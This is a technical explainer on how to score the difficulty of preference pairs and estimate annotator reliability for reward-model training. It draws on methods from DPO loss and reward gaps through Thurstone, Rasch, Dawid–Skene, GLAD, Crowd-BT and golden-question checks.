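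| Implicit gap without its sign | 5.5 | Easy, because the model firmly favours one response |
| Implicit gap with its sign | −5.5 | Very hard, because the model rejects the label |
| DPO loss at that gap | 5.5 | Very hard, since a tie would give 0.69 |

The last row would be the pair's validation loss if the language model had not trained on that pair. The pair is presumably easy for someone who can check the answer, and it looks hard only because of its label.

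A mislabelled clear case therefore tends to have a high validation loss and an outside gap that is large in absolute value. If an annotator had reversed the label, an accurate reward model would give a large negative gap, which would reveal the mistake. Here the label came from the reward model itself, so the gap could only be positive. A genuine near-tie should have a small outside gap and a loss closer to 0.69.

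A wide outside gap and a high loss together don't prove that a label is wrong. A correctly labelled fifteen-digit sum could have both because the model cannot add such long numbers. Someone has to read the pair to find out whether the label is wrong or the problem is too hard for the model.

Huang and colleagues propose a score that combines both gaps, which they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta_r| - |\Delta_s|$$

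The score is high when the outside reward model finds a large difference that the language model has not yet learned. With absolute values, the mislabelled pair scores only 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset average of about 1.3. Subtracting the signed implicit gap instead would give it 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for that version, and make it a top priority for training. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels on pairs picked with absolute values than on pairs picked without them.

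The protection works only when the language model's implicit gap strongly contradicts the wrong label. If the gap had been −0.5, the alignment potential would have been 5.7, and the mislabelled pair would again have looked like excellent training data.

### Stated confidence and response time

Annotators can indicate a pair's difficulty by rating how strongly they prefer one response. On HelpSteer's scale from −3 to 3, a rating $v$ gives the score $|v|$, and a low score marks a hard pair. This requires one extra judgment per pair, or none if the project already collects graded preferences. The score reflects how close the responses seem to the annotator, but also how that annotator tends to use the scale.

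Response time can be recorded without asking annotators an extra question. People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, but they also read at different speeds, and longer responses take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. If someone took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds over three pairs, the method treats the first preference as the strongest and the last as the weakest. It uses only this order, not the number of seconds.

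The reward model then learns the choices and their order together. For $k$ pairs sorted from strongest to weakest preference, where $\Delta_j$ is the reward model's own gap for pair $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{\Delta_i}}$$

The loss falls when stronger preferences get larger gaps. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary tied pair at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes all the real gaps above zero. When the group has only one pair, the formula reduces to the ordinary reward-model loss.

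In tests with artificial data, ResponseRank performed as well as ordinary training while using 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated the response times and built in a link between time and preference strength. The tests therefore show that the method can use such a link, but they don't establish that the link exists in real annotation.

They then tried MultiPref, which has real response times from 227 crowdworkers, and found that the times were not a useful signal. They suggest this was because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choices. Stated strength, recorded only as slight or clear, raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, but the gain was not statistically significant. Agreement among each pair's four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points, but requires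 several labels per pair.

### Within a prompt, across a dataset or against other models

A difficulty ranking also depends on which pairs it compares. Kumar and colleagues describe Curri-DPO, a 2024 method that ranks four responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The best and worst responses form an easy pair, the best and third-best a medium pair, and the best and second-best a hard pair.

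These labels are meaningful only within a prompt. Suppose the four responses to one prompt have ratings of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and those to another have 9, 5, 3 and 1. The first prompt's "easy" pair has a gap of 3, while the second prompt's "hard" pair has a gap of 4. Curri-DPO would still present the first pair earlier. However, ranking within a prompt holds the topic and required skills constant, and it needs only an order rather than ratings on a common scale.

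The embedding score, validation loss and reward gaps can each rank every pair in the dataset on one scale. A given score then has to indicate the same difficulty for poems as for proofs. If a judge rates all poems between 7 and 9, pairs of poems will look hard because their ratings are close, even when readers have clear favourites.

In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead measure difficulty using a series of models ordered from weakest to strongest. A problem is "transitional" at level $k$ if every model below that level fails it and every model at or above it succeeds. For example, if Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fail a problem and those with 7, 14 and 32 billion solve it, the problem belongs to the 7-billion level. They discard problems with mixed results, such as one that a weak model solves and a stronger one fails, because the weak model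 may have been lucky. The method requires running every model in the series on every problem.

The idea was tested on school mathematics and chess, not on preference pairs. It could be applied to pairs by counting a model as successful when it scores the chosen response higher. Many clear cases with wrong labels would then drop out, because the strongest models should reject the wrong label. Near-ties would be harder to exclude, because five models guessing at random would still produce a transitional pattern, in which the weaker models fail and the stronger ones succeed, one time in eight.

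### Which scores track human consistency?

Among these scores, stated confidence has the most direct evidence, which comes from the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. That sample was too small to be conclusive. The HelpSteer3 test in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* adds little evidence, because the dataset's filter had already removed conflicting labels.

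Indirect evidence supports using rating gaps and outside reward gaps to estimate difficulty. In the scientific-figure test described earlier, people's choices matched an automated judge's more often when its scores were further apart. Calibration results for preference models likewise concern how often a model matches a label. Neither kind of evidence shows how consistently a person chooses, because someone could disagree with the judge or the reward model and still make the same choice every time.

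Gao and colleagues compared validation loss with the learned step, response length and machine-assigned scores, but not with repeated human choices. Qi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues assessed their scores by the performance of the models they trained. Good performance shows that a score is useful for training, but not whether people find the same pairs hard. The MultiPref experiment tested response time in the same way.

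Inamdar and colleagues compared their levels with a human measure, the ratings of chess puzzles. The average rating of transitional puzzles rose from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest. But a puzzle rating reflects how often people fail to find the best move, not how often they change their minds between two options.

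## How can a hard pair be told apart from an unreliable annotator?

An annotator who matches the majority on only 60% of pairs may be careless or may have drawn a batch of near-ties, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. School examiners have long had the same problem. Benjamin Wright, a specialist in educational measurement, complained in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* that his measured ability depended on which questions he took and who else took the test.

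The usual approach is to fit a statistical model that estimates one set of numbers for the items and another for the annotators at the same time. Each of the classic models leaves out something that matters for preference pairs, but parts of them can be combined into a model that suits them.

### Variation in the thing judged

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always pick the same one. A sample's apparent quality shifts a little each time someone looks at it. Thurstone spaced his scale so that these impressions form a bell curve, centred on the sample's scale value $S$. He named the spread of the curve, $d$, the discriminal dispersion. The judge picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. Rearranged to give a probability, the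 law is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\,r\,d_1 d_2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. For instance, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes $r$ positive.

Under this law, a pair can be hard because the scale values are close or because the impressions vary widely. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion article by Thurstone, gives an example with three samples. B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B, but each sample's dispersion is also 1.5 times that of the one below it. Judges should therefore pick the better sample 71% of the time in both comparisons, even though the gap between B and C is larger. Similarly, the two explanations of a tenancy agreement described earlier differ widely in quality,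 but a reader's impression of them depends on how closely they read.

Thurstone set out five cases that simplify the law step by step. In Case V, the simplest, the dispersions are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated, so the formula reduces to $\Phi\big((S_1-S_2)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the normal cumulative distribution function in place of the logistic function.

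Thurstone's law of comparative judgment originally concerned one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, provided the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices". The formula has no term for the person judging, so if careless people join the group, the samples appear more ambiguous.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

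Educational testing supplied a formula with a term for the person. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, multiplied a number for the person by a number for the question to get the odds of a correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_k - \delta_j)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the ability of person $k$ and $\delta_j$ the difficulty of question $j$. On a question of difficulty 0, people with abilities of 1 and 0 answer correctly 73% and 50% of the time. On a question of difficulty 3, the figures are 12% and 5%. In both cases, the more able person's odds of answering correctly are about 2.7 times the other's. Rasch showed that researchers can therefore estimate the difficulties without knowing anyone's ability, using only each person's number of correct answers. They can likewise estimate abilities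 without knowing the difficulties, using the number of correct answers to each question.

Some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination, $\gamma_j$, to allow for this:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\theta_k - \delta_j)\big)$$

*Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that this flexibility removes Rasch's clean separation of people from questions. One point of ability now multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma_j}$, which differs between questions.

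Neither formula suits preference pairs directly. In both, the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero as a question gets harder, but someone who cannot tell two responses apart still picks the better one half the time. The three-parameter model fixes this by adding a guessing floor, which for a choice between two options would make the probability of a correct answer $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(\cdot)$.

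A bigger obstacle is that a team collecting preferences usually doesn't know which answers are correct, as an examiner would. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by replacing the question with a second competitor, so that $\sigma(\theta_k - \delta_j)$ becomes $\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$. But both terms now describe responses, so the formula has no term for the annotator.

### Error rates without an answer key

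*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with mistakes in patient records, where nobody can look up the true answer. The method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each possible truth. For example, an annotator comparing two responses might pick the first 95% of the time when it is better, but also 30% of the time when the second is better. A single accuracy figure would not show this bias towards the first response.

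Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, from the user's guide to a statistical programming language, writes the model out. Nobody knows the truth about a pair, so the formula sums over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{labels on pair } j) = \sum_{z} \pi_z \prod_{k} C_k(z, y_{jk})$$

The sum runs over the possible truths $z$ (first response better, or second better), and $\pi_z$ is how common each truth is. $C_k(z, y_{jk})$ is the chance that annotator $k$ gives the recorded answer $y_{jk}$ when the truth is $z$.

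Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, whichever response is better. The first annotator picks A and the other two pick B. If A is better, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the labels were seen, the probability that A is better is now 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the annotators picked B.

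The model assumes that an annotator makes mistakes as often on near-ties as on obvious pairs, so a batch of near-ties will make a good annotator's confusion matrix look like an unreliable annotator's.

### Ability multiplied by ease

GLAD, a method for labelling images, was an early attempt to estimate the true label, the difficulty of the item and the skill of the labeler all at once. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave labeler $k$ an ability $\alpha_k$ and image $j$ an ease $\lambda_j$, which is always positive:

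$$P(\text{label correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_k \lambda_j)$$

As an image gets harder, $\lambda_j$ approaches zero and every labeler's accuracy approaches 50%, the chance level for two options. A labeler with zero ability labels at random. One with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, out of malice or because they have misread the instructions, so GLAD treats each of their labels as evidence for the other option.

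One of the paper's simulations shows why difficulty matters. Fifty labelers judged 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. All of them got the easy images right, but on hard images good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper's stated ratio of 25 good labelers to 1 bad one must be reversed, because a majority vote among mostly good labelers would almost never be wrong.

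The advantage over Dawid and Skene's method comes from how much each vote counts. A vote's proper weight is the logarithm of the labeler's odds of being right. Averaged over easy and hard images, good labelers are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%, so a method that ignores difficulty counts a good labeler's vote about three times as much as a bad labeler's. On the hard images alone, it should count about 18 times as much. Bad labelers' accuracy on the easy images therefore gives their votes too much weight on the hard ones.

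The gain on real images was smaller. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 online workers to judge, from a muscle around the eyes, whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 125 photographs, and a majority vote matched on 115. Answering "not genuine" every time would have matched the experts on 102.

If $\lambda_j$ is the size of the reward gap, GLAD is the Bradley–Terry model with a different slope for each annotator. But GLAD treats every pair as a separate item, so it ignores the information that comparisons of A with B and B with C give about A and C. It also assumes that anyone with a positive ability will be almost perfect on a sufficiently easy item, so it cannot represent a capable person who sometimes clicks without reading.

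### Annotator quality in Bradley–Terry

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, kept a score for each object, as Bradley–Terry does, and added a number for each annotator. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives annotator $k$ a probability $\eta_k$ of agreeing with the true order of a pair:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)$$

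With $\eta_k = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With $\eta_k = 0.5$, the annotator labels at random, and their labels have no effect on the scores. With $\eta_k = 0$, they reverse every preference, and the method flips their labels back. Between 0.5 and 1, the formula is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model in which the annotator answers a share $2(1-\eta_k)$ of pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues assumed that everyone had a 10% chance of answering at random, which corresponds to $\eta_k = 0.95$.

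Chen and colleagues considered basing the method on Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, but it takes more computation and performs very similarly. They also decided against an earlier model with a separate noise level for each annotator, because it could not distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who reverses the labels.

Crowd-BT cannot represent a careful annotator who often misses small differences. In the model, an annotator with $\eta_k = 0.8$ is right at most 80% of the time, however much the two responses differ in quality, whereas a careful annotator should get nearly all the obvious pairs right. The formula also has no term for a bias toward whichever response comes first.

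### A model with all the parts

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two ways in which a preference annotator can fall short. One is to answer some pairs at random, and the other is to respond too weakly to the reward gap. Putting both into one formula, with a term for position, gives

$$P_k(A \succ B) = (1-\rho_k)\,\sigma\big(a_k\,[\,r(A)-r(B)\,] + b_k\big) + \frac{\rho_k}{2}$$

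where A is the response shown first. The sensitivity $a_k$ measures how strongly annotator $k$ responds to the reward gap. The position bias $b_k$ is positive for someone who leans towards the first response and negative for someone who leans towards the second. The random rate $\rho_k$ is the share of pairs on which the annotator picks without regard to either response. Negative sensitivities can stand for reversed labels, which meets Chen and colleagues' objection to noise levels.

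The table shows how often each of four annotators with no position bias would pick the better response. The gaps are differences in the hidden reward, as in the Bradley–Terry table near the start.

| Annotator | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (sensitivity 2) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Average (sensitivity 1) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Dull (sensitivity 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
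| Sharp, but answers 40% of pairs at random | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A reliable annotator who sees only near-ties is right 60% of the time, while a less reliable one who sees only pairs with a gap of 3 is right 82% of the time. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would put the less reliable annotator first.

The dull and distracted annotators in the last two rows are also easy to confuse, because they look almost the same at a gap of 3. At a gap of 8, the dull one is nearly always right, but the distracted one still gets one pair in five wrong. Very obvious pairs are therefore useful for catching inattention, though they are of little use for comparing how well annotators detect small differences.

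### What shared pairs expose

Suppose the sharp annotator and the dull one have no pairs in common, and we know the better response in every pair. We still couldn't tell from their scores of 60% and 82% who is sharper, because the formula uses only the product of sensitivity and gap. That product is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the sharp annotator and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the dull one. If their sensitivities were swapped and the gaps were 0.8 and 0.75, the scores would be the same, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

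If both annotators judge the same 100 pairs, each with a gap of 1, the sharp one should be right on about 88 and the dull one on about 62. Since the pairs are the same, the difference has to come from the annotators.

Usually nobody has the right answers, so a disagreement between two annotators doesn't show which of them is wrong. Adding a third annotator makes it possible to compare their reliability. If the average annotator from the table also judges these pairs, the sharp and average annotators should agree on 68% of them, the sharp and dull on 59%, and the average and dull on 56%. The sharp annotator can then be identified as the one the others agree with most.

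The accuracies themselves follow from these three rates, as long as people make their errors independently. If annotators 1 and 2 are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Writing $m_{12}$ for the left-hand side, and $m_{13}$ and $m_{23}$ for the other two pairings, the shared terms cancel:

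$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

For the sharp annotator, the unrounded values give 0.352 × 0.187 / 0.113, or about 0.58. The square root is 0.76, so $p_1$ is 0.88, which matches the figure in the table and is calculated without an answer key.

This shortcut needs pairs of equal difficulty. When the gaps vary, the full model has to estimate them along with the annotators' numbers, but it still relies on annotators labeling some of the same pairs. If one annotator shares pairs with a second, and the second with a third, all three can be put on the same scale even if the first and third share none.

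### Estimating the numbers

The rewards would be easy to estimate if the annotators' traits were known, and the traits would be easy to estimate if the rewards were known. Chen and colleagues therefore alternate between the two. For the combined model, the procedure would be:

1. Set every sensitivity to 1, every position bias to 0 and every random rate to something small, such as 0.05.
2. Keep those numbers fixed, and find the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable.
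3. Keep the rewards fixed, and find the sensitivity, bias and random rate that make each annotator's own labels most probable.
4. Rescale so that the typical sensitivity is 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, suppose one sharp annotator prefers A and two dull ones prefer B, with no position bias or random answers. The labels are most probable when A is better by about 0.47, so the estimate favors A even though two of the three annotators chose B.

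If all three had preferred A, no finite gap would fit best, because a wider gap would always make the labels slightly more probable. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary object that beats each real object once and loses to each once, which pulls extreme scores back. A prior, or starting assumption, that huge gaps are unlikely has the same effect.

Alternating can also settle on a local optimum. Chen and colleagues found that starting from the assumption that every annotator is perfect worked better than trying several random starting points, because most annotators are good. When many are unreliable, they suggest starting from each annotator's score on a few pairs with expert labels.

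Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD use a slightly different version of this alternating procedure, called expectation–maximisation. Instead of step 2, they compute the probability of each possible true label, as in the calculation that gave A a probability of 0.8. Dawid and Skene described expectation–maximisation as "slow but sure", but thirty years later GLAD processed a million images in about ten minutes on one processor core.

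### Fixing the scale and the sign

Doubling every reward gap and halving every sensitivity leaves each product unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Reversing the sign of every gap and every sensitivity also leaves the predictions unchanged, but then all the annotators prefer the worse response. The square root above has the same sign problem, since −0.76 fits as well as 0.76 and implies an accuracy of 12% instead of 88%. *Model Identification in IRT and Factor Analysis Models* calls the scaling problem multiplicative aliasing and the sign problem reflective invariance.

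The analyst has to set the scale and the sign by convention. Thurstone took one specimen as the zero of his scale and its dispersion as the unit. Stan's *Item-response theory models* assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and allows only positive discriminations. For preference pairs, setting the typical sensitivity to 1 fixes the scale. Assuming that most annotators do better than chance fixes the sign, and so does including a few pairs with known answers.

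Rewards also need a zero point, because adding the same amount to both responses' rewards does not change the predicted preference. In preference data for language models, people compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. A reward of 2 for a poem and 1 for a proof does not mean the poem is better. Reward gaps in the model are still comparable across prompts if the same annotators, or annotators linked by shared pairs, judged both.

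If every annotator sees A first, a preference for A could come from its quality or its position. Showing the pair in both orders separates these effects, because swapping the responses reverses the quality gap between the first and second responses but does not change the position bias.

Because the scale is a convention, a sensitivity of 2 means only "twice as sensitive as the typical annotator on this project". If every annotator grew tired and became half as sensitive, the fitted gaps would halve and the sensitivities would stay the same, just as if the pairs had been closer. To tell these two cases apart, the project would need some pairs that a rested group had also judged.

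Priors can also affect the results more than one might expect. In the Stan guide's simulation of 400 students and 100 questions, with a quarter of the answers missing, the estimates were still fairly sensitive to the choice of prior.

The combined model also assumes that each response has one reward for everybody. If people are firmly divided 60 to 40 between A and B, it will estimate a small gap between the two rewards. If the minority keeps disagreeing with the majority on other pairs, it will instead estimate low or negative sensitivities for the minority. A bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses, will affect the estimated rewards. The model cannot distinguish a small gap from Thurstone's other kind of hard pair, in which the gap is wide but impressions of the responses vary. Giving each pair its own discrimination, as the two-parameter model does for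 questions, would not help by itself, because the labels would depend only on the product of the discrimination and the gap.

### The psychometric function

Each row of the table above, plotted against the gap, traces a curve that psychologists call a psychometric function. It gives the probability of a response for each size of difference between two stimuli. In the combined model, sensitivity sets the curve's slope, and the random rate sets how far its ends stay from 0 and 1.

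Position bias shifts the curve sideways. The annotator picks each response half the time when the gap equals $-b_k/a_k$. With a bias of 0.5 towards the first response, a sharp annotator reaches that point when the second response is better by 0.25, and a dull one only when it is better by 1. The same bias therefore makes a dull annotator favour the worse response over a wider range of gaps.

The ends of the curve also depend on the task. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, tested programs that remove noise from recorded speech, and fitted different curves for hearing a difference and for having a preference. To test hearing, they played three recordings, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. A listener who hears no difference is still right a third of the time, so the curve starts there:

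$$P(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta D)$$

$D$ is the difference between the two versions on some automatic measure of sound quality, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the curve's position and slope. In a separate test, listeners heard two recordings and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or answered "no preference". The chance that a listener states a preference has no guessing floor, since nobody has to choose:

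$$P(\text{states a preference}) = \sigma(\alpha' + \beta' D)$$

### "Cannot tell them apart" and "does not mind which"

When annotators must choose between two options, their labels split about evenly if they cannot tell the options apart or if they can but have no preference. Testing separately whether they can tell the options apart and whether they prefer one distinguishes these cases.

| Odd-one-out test | Preference test | Likely explanation |
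|---|---|---|
| About a third correct | Mostly "no preference" | Listeners cannot tell the recordings apart |
| Well above a third | Mostly "no preference" | They can, but do not mind which they hear |
| Well above a third | Most choose the same recording | They share a preference |
| Well above a third | Choices split between the two | Their tastes differ |
| About a third correct | Choices split between the two | They are guessing, though they need not |

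Jepsen and Jensen tested 92 listeners on speech processed by four noise-removal systems and on the original clean speech. Listeners picked the odd recording out of three in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%. If they guessed whenever they didn't hear the difference, they heard it in only about 55% of trials. Yet they stated a preference in 68% of trials. Some of those preferences may have been guesses, although picking the odd one out of three could also be harder than comparing two.

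Listeners could distinguish recordings produced by the MambAttention system from clean speech more often than chance, but on average they liked the two equally. The average does not show how many listeners answered "no preference", so it cannot show whether they were indifferent or divided. When listeners compared two other systems, MeanFlowSE and StoRM, they stated a preference in about half of the trials, and those preferences did not clearly favour either system.

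Listeners can still prefer one system over another when the difference is hard to hear. MambAttention and MeanFlowSE were the hardest systems to tell apart, with 56% correct answers, but listeners tended to prefer MambAttention. These comparisons between systems are rough, because each pairing used different recordings, and each recording and pairing had only about 19 odd-one-out judgments. Accuracy also depended heavily on the recording, with averages ranging from 34%, which is almost pure guessing, to 100%.

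The study's results also suggest that a machine's score gap can be a poor guide to which pairs people will find hard. PESQ, a widely used automatic measure of speech quality, had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how often listeners could hear a difference. The best of the 20 measures reached 0.62.

For written responses, the odd-one-out test would be too easy because anyone can see that two texts use different words. A useful test would ask about the difference that matters, such as which explanation of a tenancy agreement gives the correct notice period. Annotators who cannot answer may need more time, better instructions or the agreement itself. If they answer correctly and still have no preference, the pair is a tie for them, and checking more carefully will not change that.

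## What data do these models need, and what have they found?

Most preference datasets hold one label per pair. If a model has a separate reward gap for each pair and a separate sensitivity for each annotator, it can always fit such data perfectly with every label correct and every gap enormous. Even a thousand labels from one annotator cannot rule out this explanation if nobody else has judged the same pairs. Position bias is the only annotator trait that can still be detected. For example, someone who picks the first response 70% of the time when the order is random is biased towards it.

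The overall share of correct labels is not enough to tell whether annotators are sensitive to differences in reward or the responses they compare are just very different. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates this share for a typical spread of reward gaps and shows that it depends only on the annotators' sensitivity multiplied by the spread. About 67% of labels are correct when the product is 1, and about 78% when it is 2.

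Information from outside the labels can help. A reward model scores responses from their text, so after training on thousands of pairs it can estimate the gap in a pair that has a single label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved how far this can go. Suppose we know every true gap $d$, and someone has reversed each label with a probability of one half. The best possible guess about whether a particular label was reversed is wrong with probability

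$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is the rate at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labels will favor the worse response, such as 27% at a gap of 1. Finding every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$, which is 11 for UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs. At that gap, an honest annotator would pick the worse response about once in 60,000 comparisons.

The limit applies to judging single labels, not annotators. When the gaps are known to be about 1, a hundred labels are enough to distinguish a reliable annotator from an unreliable one, even if nobody can say which labels were mistakes. If the gaps are unknown, a project has to collect its labels differently.

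### Several annotators per pair

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much each additional rater helps. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot responses, and had 94 people in the United States rate the responses from 1 to 100. About half read the responses and the rest heard them as synthetic speech. Each response received 8 to 10 ratings in each form.

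Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this formula to their single-rater figures. The last column uses the study's pay of $12 an hour and its average of 79 seconds per text comparison, and excludes platform fees.

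| Raters | Reliability, text | Reliability, audio | Pay per text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | $0.26 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | $0.79 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 | $1.05 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $2.37 |

A reliability of 0.5 is conventionally considered moderate and 0.75 good, so text needs four raters for moderate reliability and ten for good. At these rates, labelling 61,000 pairs once would cost about $16,000, and labelling them nine times would cost about $145,000.

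These figures probably overstate how reliable the data is as a source of preferences. They describe how consistently people rate 200 responses spread over 100 prompts, and part of that consistency comes from some prompts getting better responses than others. A preference label depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. When Broukhim and colleagues compared the average ratings of readers and listeners, the two groups favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of this disagreement is a real effect of the medium, since the shift between text and audio varied across prompts by more than chance would explain.

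Pairs also differ in how many raters they need. In a resampling test, a single rater picked the same winner as the full panel 76–78% of the time on the pairs that an AI judge scored furthest apart, and 49–52% of the time on those it scored closest together. Broukhim and colleagues therefore suggest hiring two raters for a text pair when the AI's scores differ by more than 23 points and three otherwise, which saves about a third of the cost on the wide-gap pairs. For text, the AI's score gap had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with human agreement, so this rule will assign too many or too few raters to many pairs.

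### Repeated pairs and overlapping batches

Having several raters judge the same pair shows how much they disagree about it, but estimating each rater's reliability requires the same raters to judge other pairs in common. If each rater judges only one pair, disagreements can't be traced to unreliable raters.

Showing someone the same pair twice measures their consistency directly, but it requires a second label and a gap long enough for them to forget their first choice. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each person repeated only seven or eight comparisons, so each person's agreement rate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take nearly 90 repeats per person. When nobody else judges the pair, repeats also cannot show whether someone changed their answer out of carelessness or because the two options were nearly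 tied.

Annotators can label some of the same pairs without greatly reducing the number of different pairs a project covers. If 100 annotators each give 500 labels, and 50 of those labels are for the same 50 pairs, the project covers 45,050 different pairs, compared with 50,000 without the overlap. Each annotator's accuracy on the shared pairs then has a standard error of about 6 points, and all 100 annotators are on one scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend three to five ratings per output and warn that repeated ratings are not enough without links between groups of raters.

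Items that appear in many comparisons can also provide links. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fit a Bradley–Terry model that gives each worker a sensitivity from −1 to 1, without using questions with known answers. Their larger dataset has 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces is older. It covers 9,150 faces, so each face appears in about 55 comparisons on average. The method ordered 79.21% of face pairs correctly by age, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. On a smaller dataset of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%.

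The gain on faces was tiny because the dataset's builders had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference, so few bad workers remained. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated badly, while the methods that model reliability deteriorated much less. Estimating reliability therefore helps more when the crowd has not been screened. Data for language models would also lack most of the links, because a response usually appears in only one pair or one person's ranking.

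### Questions with known answers

A golden question is a pair with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary pairs to check annotators' work. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that it needs a near-certain answer and should look like every other pair. If careful annotators would split 50/50 on a question, their answers can't be used to identify careless ones. If annotators can recognise a test, they can take care on that question alone.

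To find candidate golden questions, the researchers run a reward model over unlabelled pairs and keep those on which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. Experts can then check this shortlist. In an experiment with 90 online annotators, the researchers compared golden questions with a common survey check, an instruction like "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than those who missed at least one. This difference was larger than when annotators were split by their answers to the instructed questions.

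Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. A handful is too few, as the annotators in the earlier table show. Someone who answers 40% of pairs at random still gets about 80% of very obvious pairs right, and has an 11% chance of answering ten questions without an error. With 20 questions, the chance falls to about 1%. But an attentive person who is right 99% of the time would miss at least one of the 20 questions 18% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would also exclude good annotators.

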